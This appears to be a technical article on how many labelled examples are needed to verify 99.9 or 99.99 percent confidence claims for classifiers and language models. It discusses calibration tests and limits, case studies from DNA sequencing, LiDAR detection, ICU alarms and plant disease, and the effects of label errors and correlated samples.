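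The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, originally developed for logistic regression, compares observed and predicted counts group by group. It divides each squared difference by the variation expected from chance, adds up the results and compares the total with the chi-squared distribution. That distribution is a good approximation only if each group has several predicted errors. A common rule of thumb is at least five, which neither group in the example reaches.

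*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, consistency sampling, which uses simulation to estimate how large a calibration error could arise by chance. Testers keep the real scores but simulate outcomes as if every score were correct. They repeat this thousands of times and check how often the simulated data look at least as badly calibrated as the real data. The method still works when errors are rare, but it cannot make up for having few of them.

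Both kinds of test start from the hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated, which no real model is. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the tests will therefore always reject this hypothesis if the sample is large enough. In the top band, the more common problem is a sample too small to reject anything. For example, a detector with an average confidence of 99.95 percent on 1,000 images should make half an error on average, and a test at the 5 percent level rejects its calibration only if it makes at least three. A detector with a true error rate of 0.2 percent, four times what it reports, would still pass 68 percent of the time. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the miscalibration, which passing the test does not provide.

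### How precisely anyone can measure calibration

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how precisely any method can measure ECE from randomly drawn examples. The typical error of the estimate is at least about

(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

*m* is the number of labelled examples and ε is the model's error rate on them. *L* limits how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. If *L* is 1, the gap can differ by at most 0.01 between outputs scored at 98 percent and 99 percent. This rate is called minimax because it describes how well the best method performs on the hardest pattern of miscalibration. It leaves out constant factors, and Wang's proof that no method can do better also leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved.

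The formula comes from a trade-off in the number of bins. With *B* bins of equal width, the gap can vary by up to *L*/*B* within a bin, and averaging may hide that variation. Using more bins reduces the variation but increases the random error, which is about √(ε*B*/*m*). *L*/*B* equals the random error when *B* is (*L*²*m*/ε)^(1/3), and substituting this value gives the rate above.

For an error rate of 0.001, 30,000 labels and *L* = 1, the formula gives a floor of about 0.003, three times the error rate. Lowering the floor δ to half the error rate, 0.0005, takes *L*ε/δ³ = 8 million labels. At an error rate of 0.0001, the same relative precision takes 800 million labels. By this formula, an extra nine multiplies the number of labels needed by 100, compared with 10 for a zero-failure test.

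Wang also finds that no method can reliably detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself when *m* × ε, the number of labels times the error rate, is below about 1. For an error rate of 0.001, this threshold is about 1,000 labels, enough to expect one error. The zero-failure test uses the same arithmetic but needs about three times as many labels because it has to reach 95 percent statistical confidence.

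The limit already matters at ordinary error rates. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 questions. For a model that gets 16 percent of them wrong, Wang puts the floor at about 0.025 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. Two models can therefore differ measurably in accuracy while the difference in their calibration can't be distinguished from noise. Wang argues that a much-cited result from Guo and colleagues, an ECE of 0.012 after recalibration, is also below the floor.

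### Does the limit hold at 99.9 percent?

The figure of 8 million depends on assumptions that fit poorly at such low error rates. The trade-off behind it uses bins that cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with errors equally rare in every bin. But a calibrated model with an error rate of 0.001 has an average confidence of 99.9 percent, so nearly all its scores must be close to 100 percent. Wang's proof of the lower limit assumes that the scores fill a window centred on 1 − ε. When ε is 0.001, that window can be at most 0.002 wide, because confidence cannot exceed 100 percent. The headline formula omits this width, which it treats as a constant.

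Restoring the width lowers the floor. If all the scores lie between 99.9 and 100 percent, the bins only have to cover a range of 0.001, which has the same effect as multiplying *L* by 0.001. The floor for 30,000 labels then falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, and lowering it to half the error rate takes about 8,000 labels.

The formula fits a detector better when its scores are spread out. Suppose the robot's detector has an error rate of 2 percent over all its images, with most of the errors at lower confidence. With 30,000 labels, the floor for its overall ECE is about 0.009, nine times the target error rate in the top band. No ECE from such a test, however small, could confirm a claim of 99.9 percent.

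Smoothness is also hard to check near the top. Wang estimates *L* from 20 bins, each 50 times as wide as the range from 99.9 to 100 percent, and caps the estimates at 5. Within that range, a gradual improvement in accuracy can require a larger *L*. If the error rate falls from 1 percent at a score of 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent at a score of 99.99 percent, the gap between score and accuracy shrinks by 0.0081 while the score rises by 0.0009, so *L* has to be at least 9.

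The error rates in the experiments with real models are much higher than these. The lowest is 3.9 percent. The highest is 100 percent, on a test with two possible answers, which points to a fault in the set-up because guessing would get half of them right. Llama-4-Maverick had an average confidence of 99 percent on MMLU, which predicts about 140 errors in 14,042 questions, but it made about 3,800. A pooled test would have detected miscalibration of that size with a few dozen labels.

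Wang's paper also gives a much lower limit, √(ε/*m*), for a model whose scores are all the same. Counting errors is enough to achieve it. For an error rate of 0.001 and 30,000 labels, the limit is about 0.0002, less than a fifth of the error rate. Testing a single score level needs fewer labels because every label contributes to one average. Over the whole range, testers must also find out where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, because the two do not cancel in ECE.

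| What the labels have to show | Labels at an error rate of 0.001 | Labels at an error rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in one fixed band is at most the target (zero-failure test) | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Gap in one fixed band, to within half the error rate | about 4,000 | about 40,000 |
| ECE over all scores, to within half the error rate (Wang's formula, *L* = 1) | about 8 million | about 800 million |

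The top row is calculated at 95 percent statistical confidence, while the other two leave out constant factors. At that confidence level, measuring the gap in one fixed band takes about 15,400 labels for an error rate of 0.001. This measures only the average gap, so overconfidence at 99.99 percent can still cancel out underconfidence at 99.91 percent.

### Assessment without labels

Wang proves that having a model assess itself, or having another model grade it, cannot establish calibration if correct labels are never used. Developers might hope to use these methods because labels are expensive.

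Suppose the robot's detector reports 99.99 percent on every image in a test. It might be wrong once in 10,000 images or once in 100, and the images, the scores and everything inside the program could be identical in both cases, with only the true labels differing. A method that doesn't use those labels must then give the same estimate of calibration error in both cases. The true calibration errors are 0 and 0.0099, so in at least one case the estimate is off by at least 0.00495, about 50 times the error rate that the detector's scores imply, and more unlabelled images or computing power would not help.

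The argument also applies to a language model that grades another model's answers, if the grader is given only the inputs and the answers. But this is a worst-case result, and outside knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds. For example, the grader's disagreements with the detector are informative if someone has measured how often the grader is right on similar images. That measurement requires labels, though, and the grader would still miss any mistakes it shares with the detector.

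According to Wang, access to the model's internal workings does not help either, unless it narrows the possible miscalibration to a few unknown numbers. For instance, a developer might assume that all the raw scores are too large by the same factor. The developer could then estimate that factor from errors at 90 percent confidence and use it to calculate the error rate at 99.9 percent. This could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but only labels from the top band can show whether the assumption holds there.

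Wang also reports that language models' confidence usually had no significant correlation with the size of their miscalibration. This adds little to the proof, because some of the correlations may rest on very few points. Three of them are −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is the p-value a correlation of that size would have across only three bins. With so few points, a test would be unlikely to find a significant relationship even if one existed.

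### Confidence intervals for calibration error

Newer methods give a range or an upper bound for the calibration error instead of a single estimate. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) construct an interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. They found that the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the test data, produces intervals that miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. Their intervals correct this, but the guarantee holds only for large samples.

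Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval touches zero, a provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. This argument would be weak for the top band, because squaring makes small gaps count even less. Suppose the robot's detector has a gap of 0.03 on the 80,000 images outside the top band. The overall calibration error is 0.0268 if the top band is perfectly calibrated, and only 0.0272 if the detector is wrong on 1 percent of the images it scores at 99.99 percent.

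*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on calibration error that are valid for any sample size. Estimating calibration error requires some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. The paper's method adds a little random noise to every score, which guarantees the assumption it needs, that accuracy changes smoothly with the score. In the paper's experiments, the noise barely affected how well the classifiers separated the categories, and about 10 million labelled examples gave a bound within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true calibration error. At the theoretical rate, a margin ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many examples, so a margin of 0.001 would take about 10 billion.

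The noise would also move most outputs out of the band that a safety claim is about. Ciosek and colleagues set the scale of the noise at about 0.016, and the top band is only 0.001 wide. Of the outputs scored at 99.95 percent, only about 4 percent would still be above 99.9 percent. Their alternative to adding noise is to assume a limit on how much accuracy can go up and down as confidence rises, for example that it never falls, but that method needs even more data.

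In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that is closer to what a safety claim needs. They observe that decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold. A doctor rarely has to distinguish a risk of 73 percent from one of 74 percent, but may have to act above 80 percent. Their Cutoff Calibration Error therefore covers every interval of scores, including 99.9 to 100 percent. To calculate it, they take the difference between predicted and observed errors in each interval, as a share of all outputs, and report the largest. In the example with 200 errors where the scores predict 2, the difference for the top band is 198 in 100,000, or 0.00198.

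Testers can estimate this measure without assuming smoothness. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this is impossible for the ECE of a model with continuous scores. At 95 percent statistical confidence, their margin of error for *n* labelled examples is about 22.4/√*n*. For 100,000 images this is 0.071, and because the top band holds a fifth of the images, the margin for the gap inside it is 0.35. Reducing the top band's margin to 0.001 would take about 12.6 billion labels. The number is so high largely because the guarantee covers all intervals at once, including any that the testers pick after seeing the results. If they fix the interval from 99.9 to 100 percent in advance, they can use the pooled test or a zero-failure test on that band alone.

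## What labelled test sets have shown so far

Testing the top band on its own takes thousands of labelled outputs from that band. DNA sequencing is one of the few fields that have them. A sequencing machine reads a piece of DNA as a string of letters, called bases, and assigns a confidence to each one. Researchers can compare the string with a known sequence of the same DNA, which gives millions of labels from a single experiment. Published tests of car detectors, hospital alarms and plant-disease classifiers have used far fewer labels.

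### DNA sequencing

Sequencing machines report their confidence in each base as a quality score, *Q* = −10 log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. A score of 30 means 99.9 percent confidence and a score of 40 means 99.99 percent, because each additional ten points divides *p* by ten.

*Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities* (Ewing and Green, 1998) explains how phred, the program that gave the scale its name, computes these scores. Sequencing machines of that period produced a trace, a curve with roughly one peak per base. For each base, phred took four measurements of the nearby peaks, such as how evenly they were spaced, and used them to look up the score in a table of 2,011 lines. Ewing and Green built the table from 8.2 million bases whose correct letters they knew. They estimated the error rate for each line by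 adding one to both the number of errors and the number of bases, then dividing errors by bases.

Even a line with no errors therefore had to cover at least about 9,000 bases to get a score of 40. By the rule of three, 9,000 bases without an error give an upper bound of 0.00033 on the error rate, more than three times the rate that a score of 40 implies. The procedure also searched 6.25 million combinations of cut-offs for those with the lowest error rates, which favours combinations that did well by chance. The scores therefore needed a test on new data.

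Ewing and Green ran that test on 29 million bases from 58 cloned stretches of worm and human DNA whose sequences were already known. About half of the bases scored above 30. The last column below is the number of bases multiplied by the error probabilities that their scores imply.

| Score | Reported confidence | Bases tested | Errors the scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 35 | 99.92 to 99.97 percent | 3,588,983 | 1,100 to 2,900 |
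| 36 to 40 | 99.975 to 99.99 percent | 4,502,528 | 450 to 1,100 |
| 41 to 45 | 99.992 to 99.997 percent | 3,447,102 | 110 to 270 |
| 49 | 99.9987 percent | 469,779 | 6 |
| 51 | 99.9992 percent | 2,432,489 | 19 |

Below a Phred score of 20, which means 99 percent confidence, predicted and observed error rates agreed very well. Above 20, small biases appeared and grew with the score. Phred predicted slightly too many errors for DNA prepared with dye-primer chemistry and too few for DNA prepared with dye-terminator chemistry.

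Only 2 percent of the training bases came from dye-terminator chemistry, in which the peak after certain bases can disappear and phred may read a small noise peak as a base instead. About 85 percent of the confident dye-terminator errors that Ewing and Green inspected were a missing G after an A or a missing A after a T. Such errors are a small part of the total at low scores, but there are few other errors at high scores, so a single kind of error that was rare in the training data can noticeably raise the error rate there.

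Even 29 million labels are too few to measure the error rate precisely at the highest scores. With 19 errors predicted at a score of 51, the error rate there can be estimated only to within about 45 percent. Ewing and Green also analysed the data in four groups, and the smallest group had 28,322 bases at that score, with 0.2 predicted errors.

Ewing and Green at first found more errors at scores of 40 and above than the scores predicted. Some of these were not phred's mistakes. A few reads (the strings that the machine produces) came from contaminating DNA, for example, or from a cloned copy that had mutated, so phred may have read the molecule correctly even though it differed from the reference. They removed 45 of the 53,275 reads, each with at least two apparent errors at scores of 40 or more. Those reads contained at least 90 apparent errors in total, while the scores above 40 in the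 remaining data predict only about 130 to 300. Fewer than one read in a thousand was therefore enough to distort the measured error rate at 99.99 percent. The correction could only lower that rate, because they inspected only reads that disagreed with the reference.

The test covered only the parts of each read that a program could match to the reference. In the other parts, Ewing and Green sometimes found short runs of high-scoring bases that were clearly wrong. Someone using a new read does not know in advance which parts will match.

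Modern machines read far more DNA, and the evidence on their scores is mixed. In 2011, *Evaluation of genomic high-throughput sequencing data generated on Illumina HiSeq* found that observed error rates matched the predicted rates well. *Beyond the base pairs* (2024) compared two later machines, the NovaSeq 6000 and the DNBSEQ-T7, which gave scores of 30 or more to about 90 percent of bases in whole-genome data. Recalibrating the scores against the reference showed that both machines' scores had overstated the share of high-quality bases, and that the DNBSEQ-T7's scores were less accurate than the NovaSeq 6000's. The samples had been chemically treated to change some bases, which complicates the comparison.

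Some DNA sequencers now report 99.99 percent confidence, a score of 40, for most of the bases they read. According to *Whole-genome sequencing with AVITI and NovaSeq X Plus reveals comparable performance* (2026), the AVITI gives 84.0 to 88.5 percent of bases a score above 40. The NovaSeq X Plus reports only four scores and labels everything from 30 upwards as 40, so a 40 from this machine may mean only 99.9 percent confidence.

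*Measuring the Accuracy of Element AVITI™ Sequencing Data*, published by the AVITI's manufacturer, Element Biosciences, describes a run in which the most common score was 44 and the predicted scores matched the observed ones well. Before the comparison, the company discarded reads that started badly, typically about 5 percent of the data, and excluded positions where people's genomes are known to differ. A poster from Element Biosciences (2024) reports scores above 50, meaning fewer than one error in 100,000 bases, but only after the researchers had dealt with errors from sample preparation and analysis. That study used model organisms and short pieces of DNA.

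At this level, the limit is the quality of the labels, not their number. In a 2017 post on the bioinformatics blog lh3, a difference from the reference counts as a machine error unless at least 35 percent of the good-quality bases at that position differ. The post describes this method as often adequate, except for scores well above 40. Element Biosciences' *Measuring what actually matters* describes a comparison that uses a better reference. It tests nine sequencing platforms against genomes assembled from the same donors, so mistakes in the standard human reference are not counted as machine errors.

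### Car detectors in laser scans

The robot's detector is more like a car detector than a sequencing machine, because people have to label its images one by one. Patel and Jung tested detectors that find cars in scans from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, in which annotators had marked the cars. For each dataset they trained four networks and counted a detection only if at least three agreed on it. This produced 27,175 detections in 3,769 KITTI scans and 40,036 detections in 6,019 nuScenes scans.

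Patel and Jung measured the uncertainty of a detection in two ways: by how much the networks disagreed about the car's position and size, and by how low their average confidence was that anything was there. The system accepts a detection if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold, so the accepted detections correspond to the top band. Before computing any results, Patel and Jung fixed three target limits on the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over all frames: 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

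The main question was whether a threshold chosen under one condition still meets the target under another. The tests compared near and far distances, clear weather and rain, and the two collections. In each condition, the 0.01 target requires 299 frames for choosing a threshold and 368 for testing it. Both collections had enough frames if every frame counts as an independent unit.

Neither had enough labelled examples for 0.001, let alone 0.0001. The largest set used to choose a threshold had 2,849 frames, slightly fewer than the 2,995 required for 0.001, and the rain set had about 390. In rain, the disagreement-based measure gave no usable threshold even for 0.01, because the frames contained too many wrong detections.

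Frames from one recording are not independent. In nuScenes, they are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same place. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each recording as one unit, which left 150 units in nuScenes and 45 in KITTI. The data could then no longer show whether a detector met or missed any of the three targets. Of 240 comparisons across conditions and limits, 168 were conclusive by frame, but only 5 were by recording. All 5 were at a limit of 10 percent, which Patel and Jung had included for exploration. With 67 nuScenes recordings for testing, the upper bound would have been 5.4 percent even if none had contained a wrong detection.

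Counting by recording may be too strict, because it ignores some of the information in each recording. But it may also be too lenient, because several nuScenes recordings can come from the same drive, with the same vehicle and weather.

In the results by frame, a threshold from one condition that met the 0.01 target in another kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. Choosing the threshold in the condition where it was used hardly helped, as the median share kept was still at most 33 percent. The networks had found only 39.8 percent of the marked cars in nuScenes to begin with, so keeping 29 percent of those leaves about 12 percent of all the marked cars.

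Some thresholds passed the test by accepting almost no detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as a frame with no errors, so a detector that accepts something in fewer than 1 percent of frames meets the 0.01 target even if everything it accepts is wrong. Patel and Jung conclude that a pass is informative only when reported with the share of correct detections kept, and that a safety argument also needs a target for missed cars. The robot's detector could likewise meet its target by reporting 99.9 percent confidence on very few images.

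A threshold can also fail in a new setting even when the uncertainty measure separates right from wrong detections better there. Researchers often measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. For the measure based on disagreement, the AUROC was 0.749 on nuScenes and 0.905 on KITTI. Yet the nuScenes threshold missed the 0.01 target on KITTI in all five random divisions of the frames, because uncertainty values were generally lower there and the same threshold let more wrong detections through. A good ranking of outputs is therefore a poor guide to the error rate above a fixed confidence level. Each dataset had its own separately trained detector, so the result does not show what would happen if one detector moved to a new place.

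### Alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a model that silences false alarms from heart monitors. The alarms warn of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be life-threatening, but 71 percent of the 5,037 alarms in the data were false. At least two experts had judged each alarm. The model silences an alarm if its estimated probability that the alarm is genuine is low enough. Syed and Yasaei set a target, which they call a budget, for the maximum share of silenced alarms that are genuine.

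The benchmark's official test set has 482 alarms, of which 137 are genuine. At a budget of 5 percent, the model silenced an average of 74.8 percent of the false alarms and 1.5 percent of the genuine ones, across three versions trained from different random starting points. The worst version silenced 259 alarms, including 3 genuine ones, which is an observed error rate of 1.2 percent, with an upper bound of 3.0 percent at 95 percent statistical confidence. Those 3 errors are 2.2 percent of the 137 genuine alarms, with an upper bound of 5.6 percent. The budget does not limit this second rate, which a doctor would probably care about more.

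Syed and Yasaei also estimated how many labelled alarms each budget needs, both for the official split of the data, using the 10 seconds before each alarm, and for their own split of all 5,037 alarms, using 60 seconds. The number needed also depends on how many candidate rules for silencing alarms the researchers try.

| Budget | Own division, 885 candidates | Own division, 59 candidates | Official division, 885 candidates | Official division, 59 candidates |
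|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | more than 8,000 | no number is enough | more than 8,000 | more than 8,000 |
| 2 percent | more than 8,000 | more than 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 percent | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 10 percent | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

These numbers count all labelled alarms, not just the silenced ones. They are projections from the scores of existing models, so a larger test might give different results.

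In one case, the model cannot meet an error budget of 1 percent, however many alarms the experts label. By the time it silences enough alarms for a useful test, more than 1 percent of the silenced alarms are genuine. More labels would only measure that error rate more precisely, and meeting the budget would take a better model. The robot's detector, too, may fail a test either because the sample was too small or because the detector is not good enough. An observed error rate below the target suggests the sample was too small, while a higher rate suggests the detector is not good enough.

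Syed and Yasaei applied the Bonferroni correction across all candidates, so testing more candidates requires more data. For a target of 0.001, the number of silenced alarms needed, with no failures among them, rises from 2,995 without the correction to 7,070 with 59 candidates and 9,777 with 885.

In their experiments, when they chose among 59 thresholds by the observed error rate alone, the error rate on new data exceeded the 5 percent limit in 10 of 15 runs. When they instead required an upper bound on the error rate to be below 5 percent, 3 of 14 runs exceeded the limit without a correction for the number of thresholds, and none of 14 did with it.

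But trying too many candidates can leave none that passes. In a stricter version, with separate data for choosing a rule and testing it, the 885 candidates produced a passing rule in only 1 of 15 runs. This rose to 8 of 15 when the first part of the data determined how many candidates to try and only the chosen rule was tested on the second part.

The model met the budget overall, but not for every kind of patient record. When a usable pulse signal was missing, 16 of 213 silenced alarms (7.5 percent) were genuine. When all the signals were present, 180 of 6,133 (2.9 percent) were genuine. Because these counts combine several versions of the model, they include the same alarms more than once, so the difference is less certain than the totals suggest.

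The alarms also came from only 2,260 recordings, and alarms from the same recording are related. Syed and Yasaei checked their results by resampling whole recordings, and none of the decisions changed, but they call the check approximate and not a guarantee.

### A plant-disease classifier with no errors above 99.9 percent

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, trained a compact model to sort photographs into 120 categories of diseased and healthy plants. It made 252 errors on 16,363 test images, an accuracy of 98.46 percent. Of these errors, 82 had a reported confidence above 95 percent, 18 above 99 percent, and none above 99.9 percent.

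Whether the last result passes a zero-failure test depends on how many images scored above 99.9 percent, which Ahmed and Abbas do not report. If 1,000 images did, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 percent, which is too high to support a claim of 99.9 percent. Even if all 16,363 images had scored that high, the upper bound would be 0.018 percent, which is still too high for a claim of 99.99 percent.

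In a separate analysis in the same paper, Ahmed and Abbas set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80 percent of the test images, or roughly 13,045, including about 42 errors. Only 18 errors had a confidence above 99 percent, so if both analyses used the same scores, fewer than 13,045 images were above 99 percent. The upper bound on the error rate above 99.9 percent confidence therefore cannot be lower than about 0.00023, and the observed error rate above 99 percent is at least about 0.14 percent.

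The band above 99.9 percent may be much smaller than that. Ahmed and Abbas trained their larger reference model with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct category at about 98 percent instead of 100. The compact model was trained partly to match a larger one, so its confidence may be lowered in the same way. A model that almost never reports 99.9 percent will make few errors at that level, however unreliable those predictions are.

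The test images also came from the same pool as the training images. Ahmed and Abbas rejected the original split of the data after finding 3,233 duplicate relationships across its training, validation and test sets. Their new split removed the duplicates they knew of, but a simple classifier that used only the borders and framing of the images still chose the right category 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent by guessing. The model may therefore have learned to recognise where a photograph came from as well as what is wrong with the plant, so its error rate could be higher on photographs from a new farm.

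### Very confident answers from language models

When a language model states its confidence as part of its answer, that figure may differ widely from the probability the model assigns to the answer when generating it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The main models tested got 16 to 29 percent of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the average probability they assigned to their answers. Anyone claiming that a language model is right 99.9 percent of the time when it is 99.9 percent confident therefore has to specify which of the two measures they mean.

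*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted answers by their wording instead. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 15.22 percent of the time across all languages, 11 percent in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. The overall rates for two Llama 3.1 models were 39.15 and 49.04 percent. Neither these figures nor the MMLU-Pro results give an error rate for answers stated with at least 99 percent confidence, because the MMLU-Pro results average over all levels of confidence and phrases of certainty do not correspond to a fixed percentage.

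Wang's result for Llama-4-Maverick on MMLU comes closer, since the model's confidence averaged 99 percent, but that average includes answers it gave with lower confidence. All these models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models.

About 30 labels are enough to expose overconfidence on this scale. A model that is wrong 15 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of making at least two errors in 30 answers, while a model that is wrong one time in a thousand almost never makes that many. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 labels. MMLU would provide enough if a model answered about a fifth of its questions at that confidence and got all of them right. Supporting a claim of 99.99 percent would take more than twice as many questions as MMLU contains.

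## Wrong labels and examples that are not independent

Testers can measure an error rate of 10 percent with fairly rough data, but at 0.01 percent two defects can decide the result. Some labels are wrong, as in Ewing and Green's DNA data, and some examples are so alike that they carry far less information than their number suggests, as in Patel and Jung's laser scans.

### When the labels are worse than the detector

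Suppose the robot's detector has a true error rate of 0.0001 in its top band, just good enough for a claim of 99.99 percent, and testers compare its outputs with the labels on 30,000 images. It makes about 3 real errors. If 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong, the testers also count about 30 errors on images the detector got right. With about 33 errors in total, they conclude that the detector is right 99.89 percent of the time. If the true error rate were 10 percent, the same rate of wrong labels would raise the measured error rate only to 10.08 percent.

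In a zero-failure test, one wrong label is enough to make a good detector fail. If 0.1 percent of labels are wrong, a detector that never errs has only a 5 percent chance of passing the 2,995-image test for 99.9 percent, and almost no chance of passing the 29,956-image test for 99.99 percent. To give it a 90 percent chance of passing the longer test, the labellers could mislabel at most about one image in 284,000.

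Subtracting the expected 30 label errors from the count doesn't solve the problem, because the count varies by chance by about √33, or nearly 6, which is twice the number of real errors. Even if the testers know that the labellers' error rate is exactly 0.1 percent, a count of 33 gives an upper bound of about 0.05 percent on the detector's error rate. That supports a claim of 99.9 percent but not 99.99 percent. In practice the testers would know the labellers' error rate only roughly, and if their estimate is off by a tenth, the result shifts by another 3 errors.

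Rechecking the 33 images on which the detector and the label disagree takes much less work. A careful reviewer would find that the detector was right on about 30 of them.

### Label errors in standard test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates how many labels are wrong in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

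| Test set | Contents | Share of labels wrong | Wrong labels per 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15 percent | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54 percent | 162 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90 percent | 870 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83 percent | 1,749 |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12 percent | 3,036 |

The average label-error rate over all ten datasets was at least 3.3 percent. MNIST had the lowest rate, but it was still 15 times a target error rate of 0.0001. Images that a detector scores at 99.99 percent are probably easier to label than the average image, so fewer of their labels may be wrong. But for ImageNet, the label-error rate among those images would have to be almost 600 times lower than the overall rate just to equal the target.

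Tests of language models have similar defects. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 3,662 questions from 15 benchmarks, most of which researchers regarded as nearly solved. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They removed 662 questions because the wording was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. More than half of these came from one benchmark of questions about pictures. In the other 14 benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, about 12 times as many as the 26 whose official answer they corrected.

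On four of the benchmarks, the share of defective questions was higher than the error rates developers had reported for leading models. The defects also hid real failures. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model tested (all from January 2025 or earlier) got at least one question wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues count a perfect score on a cleaned benchmark as a pass. The largest of their cleaned benchmarks has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it gives an upper bound of 1.1 percent on the error rate. All 15 benchmarks together have 3,000 questions, just enough for a single zero-failure test of a 99.9 percent claim.

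Removing ambiguous questions also narrows the claims a test can support. If the testers discard images that show only a sleeve at the edge of the frame, their result covers only clear images, but the robot's camera will still record unclear ones.

### Mistakes that the detector and the label share

Checking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. It finds images where the detector is right and the label is wrong, but misses those where both are wrong in the same way. For this reason, Vendrow and colleagues describe their count of defective questions as a lower bound.

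The detector and the labellers can make the same mistakes. A worker in dark overalls in front of a dark machine is hard for both to spot, and a detector can learn the labellers' habits from its training data. If their errors were independent, with rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, both would be wrong on one image in 10 million, and shared mistakes would hardly matter.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such learning. They compared 34 models on ImageNet photographs whose wrong labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The program that flagged the photographs used predictions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, which may explain part of this reversal.

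In the worst case, the robot's detector repeats every mistake the labellers make. If they mislabel 0.1 percent of images, the detector makes 30 errors in 30,000 images, and none shows up as a disagreement with the labels. It could then pass a test for 99.99 percent even though its error rate is ten times the target.

To limit this risk, testers can draw a random sample of the images on which detector and label agree, and check them more carefully. Northcutt and colleagues did something similar with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the program had not flagged. Experts found a fault in 16 percent of the labels, which raised the estimated share of faulty labels in the whole test set from 6 percent to about 20 percent. In most cases a second label was equally valid, but 3.2 percent of the 1,000 labels were clearly wrong and had an obvious correction. That rate implies about 1,430 such labels among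 all the unflagged photographs. The workers had found 1,428 among the flagged ones, so the targeted search had missed about half of the clearly wrong labels.

An audit of agreements is a zero-failure test too, so showing that at most 0.01 percent of agreements are shared mistakes takes 29,956 randomly chosen agreements with no shared mistakes. Without further assumptions, the cheap labels therefore don't reduce the careful checking needed, because testers who can carefully check 29,956 random images could use those images as the test.

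The ImageNet experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers. At least two experts reviewed each photograph, and they initially disagreed on 23 percent of them. At 67 seconds per image, two reviewers would need about 110 hours in total for 2,995 images and 1,100 hours for 29,956. Deciding between "person" and "clear" is quicker than choosing among 1,000 categories, but the reviewers would have to be wrong on far fewer than one image in 10,000.

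A smaller audit would be enough if the testers knew that the detector rarely repeats the labellers' mistakes. But measuring how often it does so takes a representative sample of wrong labels, and if 0.1 percent of labels are wrong, reviewers have to check about 30,000 random images to find 30 of them. It may help more to get the labels from a different kind of source, such as a pressure mat on the floor, which can detect a person whose dark clothing looks like part of a dark machine.

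### What 100 frames from one recording are worth

Correct labels are not enough if the images are closely related. To see how much information is lost, score each output as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate *p*, each score has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the examples come in groups of *m*, and any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. The number of errors in a group then has variance

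*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first term comes from the *m* examples individually and the second from the pairs they form. If different groups are independent, the error rate measured on *n* examples has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *n*\* independent draws, the variance would be σ²/*n*\*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry as much information:

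*n*\* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second frame from a recording is wrong if the first one is. Suppose the testers have 30,000 top-band frames from 300 recordings of 100 frames each. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 30,000/50.5, or about 594.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
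| 0 | 30,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.01 |

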